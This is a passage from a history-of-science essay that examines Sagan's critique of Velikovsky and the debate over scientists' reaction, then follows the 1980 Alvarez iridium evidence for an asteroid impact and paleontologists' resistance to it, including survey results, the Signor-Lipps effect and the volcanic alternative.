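and for six he printed 7.3 × 10⁻²⁸, although the correct result is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷. As velikovsky.info quotes him, hypotheses with such small odds "are usually said to be untenable."

The multiplication is valid only if the encounters are independent, like throws of a die. Repeated encounters between the same two bodies are not independent, because after a near-collision each body remains in orbit around the Sun and, unless something else disturbs it, its new orbit passes through the place where they met. Robert Jastrow, the founder of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, made this objection in the *New York Times* in December 1979. He did not accept Velikovsky's theory, but he thought Velikovsky had been the better astronomer on this point.

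Sagan had seen the difficulty. He treated the encounters as independent and added that if they were linked, one would have to ask how likely such a game of planetary billiards was, but he did not work out the answer. The Israeli science site Hayadan carries the passage in translation.

By a rough calculation, the link makes a second encounter several times as likely as the first, but still unlikely. A body on the orbit Sagan described would come back about every five years. If it crossed the Earth's orbit at the same point each time, the Earth would be within 63,000 kilometers of that point on about one return in 7,500, a chance of roughly 1 in 40 per thousand years. Sagan's own method gives 1 in 300 for a pass at that distance. The chance of a second encounter would be much higher if the two orbital periods happened to match, but each near-collision would change the periods again.

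Kogan, Velikovsky's daughter, raised a second objection in Physics Today's *Sagan versus Velikovsky* (1980). Sagan had calculated the odds of impacts, while her father had described near misses. By Sagan's own rule, a pass within ten Earth radii is 100 times as likely as a hit. He had also neglected a correction that made every encounter three times as likely. Kogan put the chance per thousand years at 1 in 100 for a pass within ten Earth radii and 1 in 4 for a pass within fifty. Sagan had justified using impacts partly by citing a tide 1,600 miles high in *Worlds in Collision*. Velikovsky had quoted that figure from a Jewish legend and explained that it meant only that the tide was tremendous.

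Kogan was right about near misses but chose too large a distance. She thought a pass at fifty Earth radii could raise the miles-high tides that her father described. The simple formula for tides gives about 40 meters for Venus at that distance, and about 5 kilometers at ten Earth radii. Her figure for ten radii gives five independent encounters a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, which is more than a trillion times Sagan's result. The probability would be higher still if the encounters were linked. The estimate depends too much on its assumptions to settle the matter.

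Sagan also miscalculated the heat of Venus. He considered only the heat the planet would have absorbed on a close pass by the Sun, and calculated that its temperature should now be 79 kelvins (−194°C). He wrote that Velikovsky had not attributed the heat to the ejection from Jupiter, although Velikovsky had listed the ejection first among his reasons for it. In 1982 another critic of Velikovsky conceded in Physics Today that Sagan's calculations were faulty, and redid the cooling problem.

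Most of Sagan's critique does not depend on either calculation. The energy needed to throw Venus out of Jupiter and the makeup of Venus's clouds still count against the theory, as do the eclipse records that Newton used. Dated records are better evidence than odds because a very improbable event can still happen, but it should leave traces.

### Why scientists reacted so strongly

De Grazia expanded the 1963 issue into a book, *The Velikovsky Affair*, in 1966. He argued that scientists had suppressed Velikovsky and that their system for judging new ideas had failed. In the second edition, de Grazia (1978) wrote that the book dealt especially with "the freedoms that scientists grant or withhold from one another." His best evidence was the 1950 correspondence. But the book also contains an essay by Velikovsky on his correct predictions, which mixes the question of whether he was treated badly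 with the question of whether his theory was right. De Grazia also could not show that a fair reading would have changed the critics' verdict.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended the scientists in 1967, in *The Growth of Science in Society*. He argued that scientists have to judge whether a claim is plausible before they examine it in detail. They could never test every claim they receive, and journals that tried would fill up with nonsense. Much of this judgment rests on experience that scientists cannot fully put into words. Polanyi knew that such judgments could be wrong, because other scientists had spent many years rejecting his theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces before they accepted it.

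Polanyi's rule explains why an astronomer could put *Worlds in Collision* aside after reading a summary, but not why anyone wrote to the publisher, since a scientist can ignore a book that seems implausible. The rule also protects mistakes that a whole profession shares. The geologists who rejected Bretz's flood without visiting the scablands, for example, were judging it by its plausibility.

In *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour* (1978), Brian Martin, an applied mathematician at the Australian National University, tried to explain scientists' anger at Velikovsky. He noted that scientists publish many theories that conflict with accepted ideas, and that most attract little attention. Velikovsky had hardly any support among established scientists, so he posed no threat from within science, but his popularity with the public set him apart. Martin concluded that scientists were defending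 their status as the people who decide what counts as knowledge.

His main evidence came from other disputes. In 1970 Paul Crutzen proposed that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and few people took notice. A year later Harold Johnston argued that supersonic airliners would release these gases and damage the ozone layer. This caused an uproar, and some critics objected that Johnston was a chemist who did not understand the weather. The comparison shows that the response to an idea can depend on whose interests it threatens. But the interests threatened in the ozone dispute were mainly those of governments and aircraft makers, which had no stake in the dispute over Velikovsky.

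The timing in 1950 partly supports Martin, because Shapley wrote to Macmillan only after *Harper's* had made the theory famous. But he had already rejected the theory in 1946, when almost nobody had heard of it. Popularity may therefore explain the campaign better than it explains the rejection. Scientists could also have worried about popularity for a less selfish reason, since a false theory misleads more people when a best seller promotes it. Martin offers no way to tell these motives apart.

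In *Beyond Velikovsky* (1984), Henry Bauer, a chemist at Virginia Tech, examined how each side had argued. He concluded that Velikovsky did not understand physical science, citing *Cosmos Without Gravitation* as evidence. He also found that many critics had relied on ridicule and authority, and had made mistakes about what Velikovsky wrote. Sagan's points about frogs and odds fit this description. But listing bad arguments on both sides can make a dispute look more even than it was. Most of the critics' errors could be corrected without helping Velikovsky's theory, which his own errors destroyed.

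Gordin argues that American scientists were quick to see danger in Velikovsky because they had just seen in the Soviet Union how a false doctrine could destroy a science once it had political support. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, won Stalin's support, and the state suppressed the teaching of genetics and dismissed many geneticists. *The Pseudoscience Wars* has a chapter on the battle over Lysenko's ideas. This history makes the American scientists' alarm easier to understand, although Velikovsky had no government behind him, and Shapley's complaint to Macmillan was about poor refereeing. Gordin worked from 156 boxes of Velikovsky's papers, which are better evidence of what Velikovsky thought than of what frightened his opponents.

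Gordin also studied the problems scientists face in deciding which fringe theories deserve a hearing. If they set the bar too low, bad theories take up everyone's time, and if they set it too high, they may shut out a good one. He thinks no rule reliably separates good theories from bad ones, because fringe authors imitate the footnotes and even the peer review of ordinary science. Loud opposition can also backfire. Lacy writes in *Science, Democracy, and the Ironies of Pseudoscience* that marketing staff at both of Velikovsky's publishers used the story of suppression to sell the book. In 1967 the Nobel laureate Harold Urey wrote to a friend that it had been a mistake to pay Velikovsky any attention. Several of the planetary scientists whom Frazier questioned in 1980 also regretted the reaction of the early 1950s.

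Lacy thinks Gordin is too quick to treat fringe science as a permanent problem. Gordin's book does not compare the Velikovsky affair with successful efforts to educate the public, such as public health campaigns, so it cannot show that scientists would always do better to keep quiet. If Morrison is right about the 1974 symposium, answering Velikovsky in public eventually worked.

Sagan, who had supported the symposium from the start, returned to the subject in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. velikovsky.info's *Carl Sagan* quotes the passage, in which he described what was wrong with the theory and then said that the worst part of the affair was that some scientists had tried to suppress Velikovsky's work.

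## Iridium at Gubbio and the asteroid hypothesis of 1980

In June 1980, a few months before *Cosmos* went on the air, four researchers at Berkeley argued in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) that an asteroid about 10 kilometers wide had struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous and caused the mass extinction. Luis Alvarez, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1968, and his son Walter worked with the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. They had originally set out to learn only how long a centimeter of clay had taken to form.

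### Earlier impact proposals

Other scientists had already blamed extinctions on impacts. In 1956 the biologist Max Walker de Laubenfels suggested that intense heat from a giant meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. As reconstructed by T. J. Perkins, who studies the historical sciences at the University of Utah, his argument was that large, exposed animals died out, while mammals, birds and small reptiles, which could shelter or lived over a wider area, survived. Plants could have grown back from roots and seeds. De Laubenfels pointed to the Siberian explosion of 1908, which had scorched and flattened the forest for many kilometers around. His hypothesis required only a larger event of the same kind. Hardly anyone took notice. He had no evidence from the rocks of an impact at the right time, and many other disasters would also kill large animals and spare small ones.

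The Canadian geologist Digby McLaren blamed a giant meteorite for an earlier extinction, in the Devonian period, when reefs around the world abruptly disappeared. He proposed this in a 1969 address to the Paleontological Society, published the next year. A memorial of McLaren from the Geological Society of America calls the proposal controversial. His main evidence was how suddenly the reefs had vanished, which did not show what had destroyed them. In the 1980s, chemists looked for traces of an impact at that level in the rock and found none.

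Harold Urey, the Nobel laureate who regretted paying Velikovsky any attention, came closer. In *Cometary Collisions and Geological Periods* (1973), he calculated that a comet of 10¹⁸ grams arriving at 45 kilometers per second would release 10²⁴ joules, enough to heat the whole atmosphere to 190°C if all the energy went into it. He thought it "possible and even probable" that a comet had destroyed the dinosaurs. He had first published the idea in the *Saturday Review of Literature*, which, as far as he knew, no other scientist read. His evidence was tektites, small pieces of natural glass that he attributed to comet impacts, because the ages of several groups of them roughly matched the boundaries between more recent geological periods. But he had no tektites from the end of the Cretaceous, and wondered whether someone might find them.

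### Using iridium as a clock

Walter Alvarez had spent several years in the hills near Gubbio, in central Italy, dating limestone by the reversals of the Earth's magnetic field recorded in it. The limestone had built up on a deep sea floor, largely from the remains of plankton. Just below the K-Pg boundary, it contains many foraminifera, single-celled organisms whose shells there reach about a millimeter across. Just above the boundary, the large ones are gone, and the typical species is too small to see with a hand lens. A layer of clay about a centimeter thick, with no shells in it, separates the two.

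Luis Alvarez first thought of measuring how long the clay took to form with beryllium-10, a radioactive isotope that cosmic rays make in the atmosphere. According to *The Day the Mesozoic Died*, an educational essay from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Walter then learned that the published half-life was wrong. The isotope decays faster than physicists had thought, and too little would be left after 65 million years, the age geologists then gave the boundary.

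Iridium dissolves readily in molten iron, so when the young Earth melted, most of its iridium sank into the core. The crust now contains less than 0.1 parts per billion, while primitive meteorites contain about 500. A part per billion is one gram in a thousand metric tons of rock. Iridium does not decay, and dust from meteorites settles over the Earth at a fairly steady rate, so a layer that took longer to form should hold more iridium. Luis Alvarez told LBL News Magazine (1979) that he later learned this idea was 25 years old and that others had already used it.

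Asaro and Michel looked for the iridium by neutron activation analysis. They dissolved the limestone in nitric acid and put the remaining clay into a nuclear reactor, where some of the atoms captured neutrons and became radioactive. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so a detector can identify the elements in a sample and, by counting the rays, measure how much of each there is. Iridium captures neutrons unusually well. The iridium-192 this produces has a half-life of 74 days, so the chemists could wait weeks for many shorter-lived isotopes to decay. For one sample, with 5.5 parts per billion of iridium, they waited almost 40 days after irradiation and then counted gamma rays for more than 16 hours.

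The Alvarezes had expected about 0.1 parts per billion if the clay had formed over a few thousand years, and practically none if it had formed faster. Instead, iridium in the clay residues rose from a steady background of 0.3 parts per billion to 9.1 at the boundary, a roughly 30-fold increase. None of the other 27 elements in the first set of measurements even doubled relative to the general pattern.

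The iridium gave an implausibly long estimate of the time the clay layer took to form. If clay had kept settling at its normal rate while the shell-making plankton were gone, the layer would have formed in about 5,000 years. Thirty times the usual iridium would raise that to 150,000 years, but Walter's magnetic record showed no such slowdown. Asaro, Michel and colleagues (1980) reported to a chemistry symposium, in *Results of a Dating Attempt*, that they had not been able to determine how long the clay took to form.

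### Denmark, New Zealand and Spain

An excess of iridium in one Italian valley might have had a local cause. Luis Alvarez said in 1979 that without a similar excess elsewhere, "we would have a hard time convincing anyone, including ourselves." Walter collected samples from the sea cliff at Stevns Klint in Denmark, where a dark clay marks the boundary. The clay contained about 160 times the background level of iridium. At Woodside Creek in New Zealand, the iridium level was about 20 times that of the neighboring limestone.

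These multiples are not strictly comparable, because the New Zealand figure is for whole rock and the other two are for the residue left after acid treatment. Measuring whole rock gave a much larger increase for the Italian samples, which Luis Alvarez (1987) put at 300 times in *Mass Extinctions Caused by Large Bolide Impacts*. Limestone is mostly calcium carbonate, which contains very little iridium, so leaving the carbonate in lowers the background far more than it lowers the peak.

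The Dutch geologist Jan Smit had been working on the same problem near Caravaca in southeastern Spain. He sampled the boundary there centimeter by centimeter and found that nearly all the foraminifera disappeared at a red layer three millimeters thick. In 1977 he had a laboratory in Delft analyze the rocks by neutron activation. Smit recalls in *The section of the Barranco del Gredero (Caravaca, SE Spain)* that the layer contained 15 to 250 times the usual amounts of nickel, chromium and several other elements. The nickel suggested an extraterrestrial source, but some rocks on Earth are also rich in nickel and chromium.

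The Delft results did not include iridium. After hearing about Gubbio, Smit asked for another check and learned that his red layer contained 28 parts per billion of iridium. He told Galarraga Aiestaran (2009), in *Detective Smit seeks the imprint of shock theory*, that the laboratory had taken the first iridium reading for an error and left it out. In his own article, he says only that the iridium was detected in 1979 with a more sensitive method. Smit and the chemist Jan Hertogen published in *Nature* in May 1980, a month before the Berkeley paper came out. Smit has not claimed priority, because the Alvarezes were the first to connect the iridium with an asteroid. He found his evidence for a sudden extinction and a chemically strange layer independently of them, but he looked for iridium only after hearing about their work at Gubbio.

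Alvarez and colleagues also considered whether the Earth could have supplied the iridium. Two older clay layers at Gubbio had no detectable iridium, so the presence of clay alone did not explain the excess. To test seawater as a source, the team analyzed water from the Pacific and found no detectable iridium. From their detection limit, they calculated that a sea 100 meters deep could have held at most 4 × 10⁻⁹ grams above each square centimeter of its floor, while a one-centimeter thickness of the Danish clay held 72 × 10⁻⁹ grams over the same area. Ordinary crustal rock had so little iridium that enough of it to explain the excess would also have added far more of the 27 other elements than the team observed.

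The Alvarez team could not completely rule out that currents had swept away the clay and left the iridium-bearing dust behind. But the currents would have needed just the right speed in both Italy and Denmark exactly when the plankton died, and at no other time the team had sampled. The team reasonably called this explanation too contrived.

### Two tests for a supernova

A supernova, the explosion of a massive star, was then a popular explanation for the extinction, and supernovas produce heavy elements such as iridium. Smit also favored one for a while. But to deliver as much iridium as the team had found at Gubbio, the star would have had to explode about a tenth of a light-year away, much closer than any star other than the Sun is now. The team put the chance of that in the last 100 million years at about one in a billion, but they had a way to test the idea, so they tested it anyway.

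A supernova should also produce plutonium-244, about one atom for every thousand atoms of iridium. This isotope has a half-life of about 80 million years, so any present when the Earth formed would have decayed by a factor of 10¹⁷, but about half of any that arrived 65 million years ago should still be in the clay. Asaro and Michel chemically separated the plutonium fraction and put it in the reactor, which would have turned plutonium-244 into plutonium-245, an isotope with easily recognizable gamma rays. They found no sign of it, although they could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. They did not consider this conclusive, because seawater might have separated the plutonium from the iridium.

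The other test avoided that problem by using iridium alone. Iridium has two stable isotopes, and in the solar system about 37.3 percent of it is iridium-191 and 62.7 percent is iridium-193. Those proportions are an average over the many supernovas whose debris helped form the Sun and planets. The ratio from a single supernova could differ from that average by as much as a factor of two. The ratio in the Gubbio clay differed from that of ordinary iridium by 0.03 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.65 percent. Chemical reactions in the sea were very unlikely to have turned a supernova's ratio into such a close match, so this was by far the stronger evidence.

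It also counted against a proposal by Napier and Clube (1979). *A theory of terrestrial catastrophism* had suggested that the solar system picks up small bodies from interstellar space as it passes through the arms of the galaxy, and that some of these had caused extinctions. Iridium from outside the solar system would probably have had a different isotope ratio.

### From Krakatoa to a dark Earth

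By the fall of 1979 the team had identified the iridium as extraterrestrial but could not explain the extinctions. Asaro remembered that Luis Alvarez came to him with a new theory once or twice a week for six weeks, and that Alvarez disproved each one himself. According to *The Day the Mesozoic Died*, these theories included a cloud of gas in the solar system's path and a flare-up of the Sun. An acceptable theory had to involve an event that could deliver the iridium, kill the plankton and the dinosaurs, and was likely to occur within about 65 million years.

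The Berkeley astronomer Chris McKee suggested an asteroid impact. Luis Alvarez at first objected that it would only raise a giant wave, which could not have killed dinosaurs in Montana or Mongolia. Then he remembered Krakatoa, the Indonesian volcano that exploded in 1883. It threw out an estimated 18 cubic kilometers of material, about 4 of which reached the stratosphere. The dust colored sunsets around the world for two years or more.

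A 10-kilometer asteroid hitting Earth at 25 kilometers per second would have released the energy of about 100 million megatons of TNT. "Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction" estimated that the impact would throw up 60 times the asteroid's mass in pulverized rock, and that enough of it would stay in the stratosphere to keep Earth dark for several years. Without sunlight, photosynthesis would stop. The floating algae at the base of the ocean's food chain would die first, followed by the foraminifera and larger animals that depended on them. Land plants could regrow from seeds and roots when the light returned, but large plant-eaters and their predators would have starved by then. No land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kilograms is known to have survived. Smaller animals might have lived on insects and rotting vegetation.

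De Laubenfels had explained much the same list of victims and survivors by heat, so the fossils alone could not show which explanation was right. *Asteroid*, a February 1980 news report in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that the scientists stressed they had not proved their hypothesis.

### Four estimates of the asteroid's size

The simplest way to weigh the asteroid was to add up its iridium. Each square centimeter at Gubbio held 8 × 10⁻⁹ grams. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters, gives the total if the layer is the same everywhere, and dividing by the share of iridium in primitive meteorites, 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, gives the mass of asteroid that carried it:

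(8 × 10⁻⁹) × (5.1 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ grams

The paper gives 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams, slightly less than its inputs yield. Only part of the asteroid would have spread worldwide, and the authors took that fraction to be 0.22, based on 4 of Krakatoa's 18 cubic kilometers of material. Dividing by 0.22 gave them a total mass of 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimeter, an asteroid of that mass would be a sphere 6.6 kilometers wide. Correcting the arithmetical slip raises the width only to 6.9 kilometers.

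Another estimate came from counting asteroids. Astronomers thought that about 700 asteroids wider than a kilometer crossed the Earth's orbit. If the number falls with the square of the diameter, about seven are wider than 10 kilometers. Each would hit the Earth on average once in 200 million years, so one of the seven should hit about every 30 million. Shoemaker, who had studied the Arizona crater, calculated more carefully and got one impact per 100 million years. There had been five great extinctions in 570 million years, roughly one per 100 million, so the Alvarez group settled on 10 kilometers. This was a good argument that such an impact was likely, but a weaker measurement of the asteroid's size because it assumed that impacts had caused the other extinctions too.

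The thickness of the clay gave a third estimate of the asteroid's width. If the layer was fallen dust, dividing its mass by 0.22 and then by 60, for the 60 parts of rock to each part of asteroid, implied an asteroid 7.5 kilometers wide.

The last check was whether the dust would have darkened the sky enough to stop photosynthesis. The Alvarez team assumed that Krakatoa's dust had blocked about 3 percent of the sunlight. A thousand times as much dust would cut the light to about 10⁻¹³ of normal, or perhaps 10⁻⁷ (about a tenth as bright as a full moon) if the dust scattered light as well as absorbing it. Either level would be dark enough, so the check could have ruled out an asteroid that was far too small, but it could not determine the size precisely.

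Denmark had about ten times as much iridium per square centimeter as Italy. Because diameter grows with the cube root of mass, the Danish figure raised the first estimate only from 6.6 to 14 kilometers. Luis Alvarez and his colleagues concluded that the asteroid was 10 ± 4 kilometers wide. They called their four methods independent, but this was only partly true. The iridium and clay estimates both used the fraction from Krakatoa, and the darkness estimate used Krakatoa's dust. The cube root also reduced the effect of any errors on the estimated diameter. Even if all of the asteroid had spread around the world, the Italian iridium would still imply an asteroid about 4 kilometers wide.

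### Problems the authors admitted

Luis Alvarez and his colleagues wrote that they had used the Krakatoa fraction only because no other figure was available, and that it "could differ seriously from the correct value" because a volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact are very different explosions. Later calculations cut the estimated darkness from years to months, and Alvarez accepted them.

They could not explain the Danish clay either. If an asteroid with 500 parts per billion of iridium had mixed with 60 times its mass of ordinary rock, the mixture should contain about 8 parts per billion. The Danish residue had 65. The clay was also short of some trace elements for no obvious reason.

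The most serious evidence against the asteroid hypothesis came from dinosaur bones in the San Juan Basin of New Mexico. The Earth's magnetic field has often reversed, and rocks record whether it pointed in its present, "normal" direction or the opposite one when they formed. At Gubbio the plankton had died out during a reversed period. In New Mexico, Robert Butler and colleagues had found the highest dinosaur fossils in rock from what appeared to be the normal period that followed. If they had matched the two sequences correctly, the dinosaurs had outlived the plankton, and one impact could not have killed both. Other geologists suspected that the match was wrong because a layer was missing in New Mexico. Butler's group argued strongly against a large gap but admitted that the question was not settled.

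### What the hypothesis predicted

Alvarez and colleagues responded to the New Mexico evidence by predicting that the difference in timing would turn out to be a mistake. Better magnetic dating could have refuted their hypothesis by showing that the dinosaurs really did die later.

They also predicted that the clay at the boundary would differ chemically from the clay in the limestone above and below it. The team had already found such a difference, especially in Denmark. This was evidence against the obvious explanation for the layer, that the usual clay had kept settling after the plankton died, because then all the clay should have been alike.

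The asteroid hypothesis predicted that the extra iridium would appear wherever the boundary was intact. By September 1980 researchers had found it at five places in Italy, two in Spain and one each in Denmark and New Zealand. All of these had been under the sea, so Asaro and colleagues wanted samples from rocks that had formed on land, where no change in seawater could have deposited the metal. They also expected platinum and related metals to occur in the same proportions as in meteorites. In the Danish clay they measured a platinum-to-iridium ratio of 2.24, close to the 1.98 found in primitive meteorites, but another chemist's figures for the same clay gave a ratio of only 0.40.

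If impacts had caused the other great extinctions, iridium should mark those levels too. But the authors allowed for an exception, because Shoemaker had pointed out that a comet made mostly of ice could raise the same dust and leave no noticeable iridium. This was physically reasonable, but it meant that a negative result would not refute their hypothesis and only a positive one would be very informative.

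The impact should have left a crater about 200 kilometers wide. Geologists knew of only three craters at least half that size. Sudbury and Vredefort were far too old, and Popigay in Siberia was probably too young and too small. "Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction" put the chance that the asteroid had landed in the ocean at about two in three. It warned that nobody was likely to find a crater there, because maps of the sea floor were still poor and much of the floor from that time had since sunk back into the Earth.

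## Resistance from paleontologists and the discovery of the Chicxulub crater, 1980 to today

The Alvarez team claimed both that an asteroid had struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous and that the impact had caused the mass extinction. Scientists could accept the impact and still doubt that it had killed the dinosaurs. Chemists and geologists could look for evidence of an impact, such as iridium, damaged minerals and a crater. To show that the impact had caused the extinction, scientists also had to know which species had died, how quickly, and whether something else had already been killing them.

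Luis Alvarez usually treated the claim that an impact had occurred and the claim that it had caused the extinction as one. In 1987 he wrote that the evidence had forced him to conclude that a mountain-sized object had hit the Earth and wiped out most of the species then living. Many paleontologists wanted to keep the two claims separate. *Off-Limits to No One* (Brysse, 2003) traces how vertebrate paleontologists came to accept the impact while most of them still rejected it as the sole cause of the extinction.

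### What scientists believed

The historian William Glen followed the dispute from the 1980s and interviewed many of the people in it. In *Science Observed*, Glen (1994) reported that most geochemists, planetary geologists and specialists in impacts, asteroids and comets were immediately sympathetic to the whole hypothesis. Vertebrate paleontologists almost unanimously opposed the idea that the impact caused the extinction. Paleontologists who studied plankton with chalky shells, whose fossils were among those that vanished most abruptly at the boundary, mostly leaned toward accepting that it did.

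Glen also found that a scientist's choice of hypothesis was a better predictor of how they would judge new evidence than their field was. Scientists may have bent the evidence to fit their choice, but the pattern could also arise because scientists who weigh evidence differently tend to choose different hypotheses.

Surveys give a rough measure of the split. In 1984 Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki polled 627 scientists in the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union. Malcolm Browne of the *New York Times* polled the 1985 meeting of the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology. In 2002 and 2003 Brysse sent questions to members of a vertebrate paleontology mailing list. Brysse also calculated the percentages for the 1984 survey from its published tables.

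| Answer | 1984, everyone (627) | 1984, mainly paleontologists (403) | Browne, 1985 (118) | Brysse, 2002–03 (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impact caused the extinction | 16.4% | 13.6% | 4% | 20% |
| An impact happened but did not cause the extinction | 31.1% | 31.5% | 43% | – |
| Gradual changes on Earth, then an impact, caused it | – | – | – | 72% |
| There was no impact | 20.7% | 20.1% | 10% | – |
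| There was no mass extinction | 10.0% | 11.9% | 27% | 4% |
| Unsure or no answer | 21.8% | 22.9% | 15% | 4% |

In each of the two 1980s surveys, about 47 percent of respondents accepted the impact, but far fewer blamed it for the extinction. By late 1996, all twelve paleontologists who answered a questionnaire in Washington accepted the impact. Six said it had killed the dinosaurs, four said it had not, and two apparently answered both yes and no. In Brysse's own survey, 23 of the 25 respondents included an impact among the causes.

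The surveys are too different to show exactly how much opinion changed. Browne asked about dinosaurs and other vertebrates, and 182 of the roughly 300 people at the meeting did not take part. Brysse's respondents were volunteers. But it is clear enough that opinion moved toward accepting an impact, since hardly any of the later respondents denied that there had been one.

### The case from the fossils

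William Clemens, the best-known opponent of the impact hypothesis among vertebrate paleontologists, worked at Berkeley, as did the Alvarezes. He and his former student J. David Archibald studied the Hell Creek Formation in Montana, where rivers laid down sand and mud near the end of the Cretaceous. The highest dinosaur bones they knew of there lay about three meters below the iridium layer. If the dinosaurs had died out before the asteroid hit, the impact could not have killed them.

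Luis Alvarez wrote in his memoirs that he could not take this seriously. He found it absurd that dinosaurs, after living for 140 million years, should have disappeared for no particular reason just 20,000 years before the greatest catastrophe known. Such a coincidence would be surprising, but Clemens thought dinosaurs had been dwindling for millions of years, not that they had disappeared suddenly.

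The count of dinosaur types seemed to support Clemens. In 1986 Robert Sloan and colleagues reported that the number of dinosaur genera (groups of closely related species) in western North America had fallen from 30 to 22 and then to 19 over the last 10 million years of the Cretaceous. However, the last of the three intervals was only half as long as each of the others, so fewer genera would be expected from it even if dinosaurs were thriving. Dale Russell had once blamed a supernova for the extinction, and he was the only vertebrate paleontologist to embrace the impact hypothesis at once. In 1975 he had corrected for uneven collecting and found no decline. Archibald replied that Russell had assumed enormous differences in collecting without showing that they were real.

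The number of survivors was another difficulty. Archibald and Laurie Bryant calculated that about 53 percent of the vertebrate species in eastern Montana had survived the boundary, which they thought was too many for the disaster the impact's supporters described. Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky reanalyzed the same fauna in 1992, dropping a correction for rare species and separating the animals by habitat. They found that 90 percent of the freshwater species had survived but only 12 percent of the land species.

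Sheehan and Fastovsky argued that a long darkness would produce this pattern because land animals depended on living plants, while many river animals ate dead matter that washed into the water. This difference in food sources is a better explanation of which animals survived than a single percentage for all vertebrates. But many supporters of the impact hypothesis had also predicted intense acid rain, which should have been especially hard on fish and amphibians. Archibald pointed out that the region lacked soils that could neutralize the acid. His objection is evidence against severe acid rain in Montana, but an impact could still have killed the land animals in other ways.

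Archibald preferred to blame a falling sea level. As the shallow seas drained from the continents, dinosaurs lost coastal plains, rivers grew longer, and new land bridges let in competitors. By his scoring, the falling sea level explained what happened to 11 of 12 groups of vertebrates, while an impact and volcanoes together explained only 5. But he had designed the explanation around those groups, and it does little to explain why plankton died in the open ocean.

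Clemens and Archibald also weakened their case by arguing both that the fossils showed a gradual extinction and that they were too scarce to support any hypothesis. Archibald has noted that only one region of the world has a good record of vertebrates right up to the boundary. Russell complained that researchers had just 311 pieces of dinosaur skeleton for the last nine million years of the Cretaceous. A record that sparse is poor evidence for either an abrupt or a gradual extinction.

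### The Signor-Lipps effect

In 1982 the paleontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained why a sudden extinction can look gradual. The last member of a species rarely becomes a fossil that somebody finds, so the highest known fossil almost always lies below the level where the species died out. The gap tends to be small for common species and large for rare ones.

Suppose that 30 species all die on the same day. In any given meter of the rock below that level, collectors have a 90 percent chance of finding each of the ten commonest species, a 50 percent chance for each of the next ten, and a 10 percent chance for each of the ten rarest. If *p* is the chance of finding a species in one meter, the chance of missing it in all of the top *n* meters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The number of species that collectors should miss in the top three meters is therefore

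10 × 0.1³ + 10 × 0.5³ + 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 8.6

The same calculation gives 3.5 species missing from the top ten meters and 15 from the top meter. Someone who took the fossils at face value would conclude that three or four species had disappeared by ten meters below the boundary, nine by three meters and half by one meter. They would see a long decline ending in a sudden extinction, although there had been no decline.

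The three-meter gap in Montana could have arisen in this way. If collectors found dinosaur bones in only 30 percent of the meters they searched, three meters in a row would be empty about a third of the time by chance. Alvarez made a statistical argument of this kind, and Archibald objected that it assumed fossils are scattered at random. They are not, because bones survive in some river deposits and decay in others. But uneven preservation can also leave a gap while the animals are still alive, so his objection did not show that the dinosaurs had died out early.

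The Signor-Lipps effect means only that a gradual pattern in the fossil record is compatible with a sudden extinction. More collecting can help distinguish a sudden extinction from a gradual one, because gaps caused by poor sampling should shrink. In the early 1980s, Peter Ward thought that ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, had disappeared about 10 meters below the boundary at Zumaia in Spain. He and others later found them much closer to the boundary, both there and at neighboring sites. In 2011, Tyler Lyson and colleagues reported finding a dinosaur horn in Montana no more than 13 centimeters below the boundary.

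Some of the early extinctions held up on closer inspection. Rudists and inoceramids, two groups of clams that had been abundant in Cretaceous seas, had died out or nearly died out well before the impact. Supporters of the impact hypothesis came to accept this, and therefore that the asteroid could not have caused every extinction near the end of the period.

Fossils can also make a species seem to have survived longer than it did, because rivers can wash old bones out of a bank and bury them again in younger sediment. Sloan's group found dinosaur remains above the boundary and suggested that some dinosaurs had outlived the impact. Archibald, who shared their belief in a gradual decline, thought the bones had almost certainly come from older rock.

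The magnetic evidence from New Mexico that dinosaurs had outlived the plankton turned out to be mistaken, as the Alvarez team had predicted. In 1985 Robert Butler and Everett Lindsay found that some of the rock had acquired its magnetism after it formed, and they revised the sequence.

### Volcanoes in India

In the late 1970s, before the Alvarezes published their explanation, Dewey McLean, a geologist at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, argued that a buildup of carbon dioxide had warmed the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous and that the heat had damaged the dinosaurs' ability to reproduce. He soon attributed the gas to the Deccan Traps, a stack of lava flows in western India formed by eruptions that released at least a million cubic kilometers of lava. The eruptions might also account for the iridium, since there is more of the metal in the Earth's mantle than in its crust.

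Charles Officer and Charles Drake of Dartmouth College became the leading advocates of a volcanic explanation. In a 1983 article in *Science*, they argued that the extinctions and the iridium more likely came from events on Earth, including eruptions and a retreat of the sea. Two years later they wrote that the iridium had settled over 10,000 to 100,000 years, far too long for one impact. Sullivan (1990) recounts in *Dino Wars* that Officer also thought the dinosaurs should have left one big bed of bones if they had all died suddenly. Alan Cutler and Anna Behrensmeyer later calculated that dinosaurs were too thinly spread and too rarely preserved to leave such a bed even if they had all died at once.

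McLean emphasized warming, but Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth profs propose new theory on dinosaur extinction* (1986) describes Officer and Drake's scenario as one of cooling and acid rain from sulfur dioxide and chlorine. The two are compatible, since sulfur from an eruption can cool the climate for a few years and carbon dioxide can warm it for thousands. But a hypothesis that allows both warming and cooling is harder to test unless its supporters say when each should have happened.

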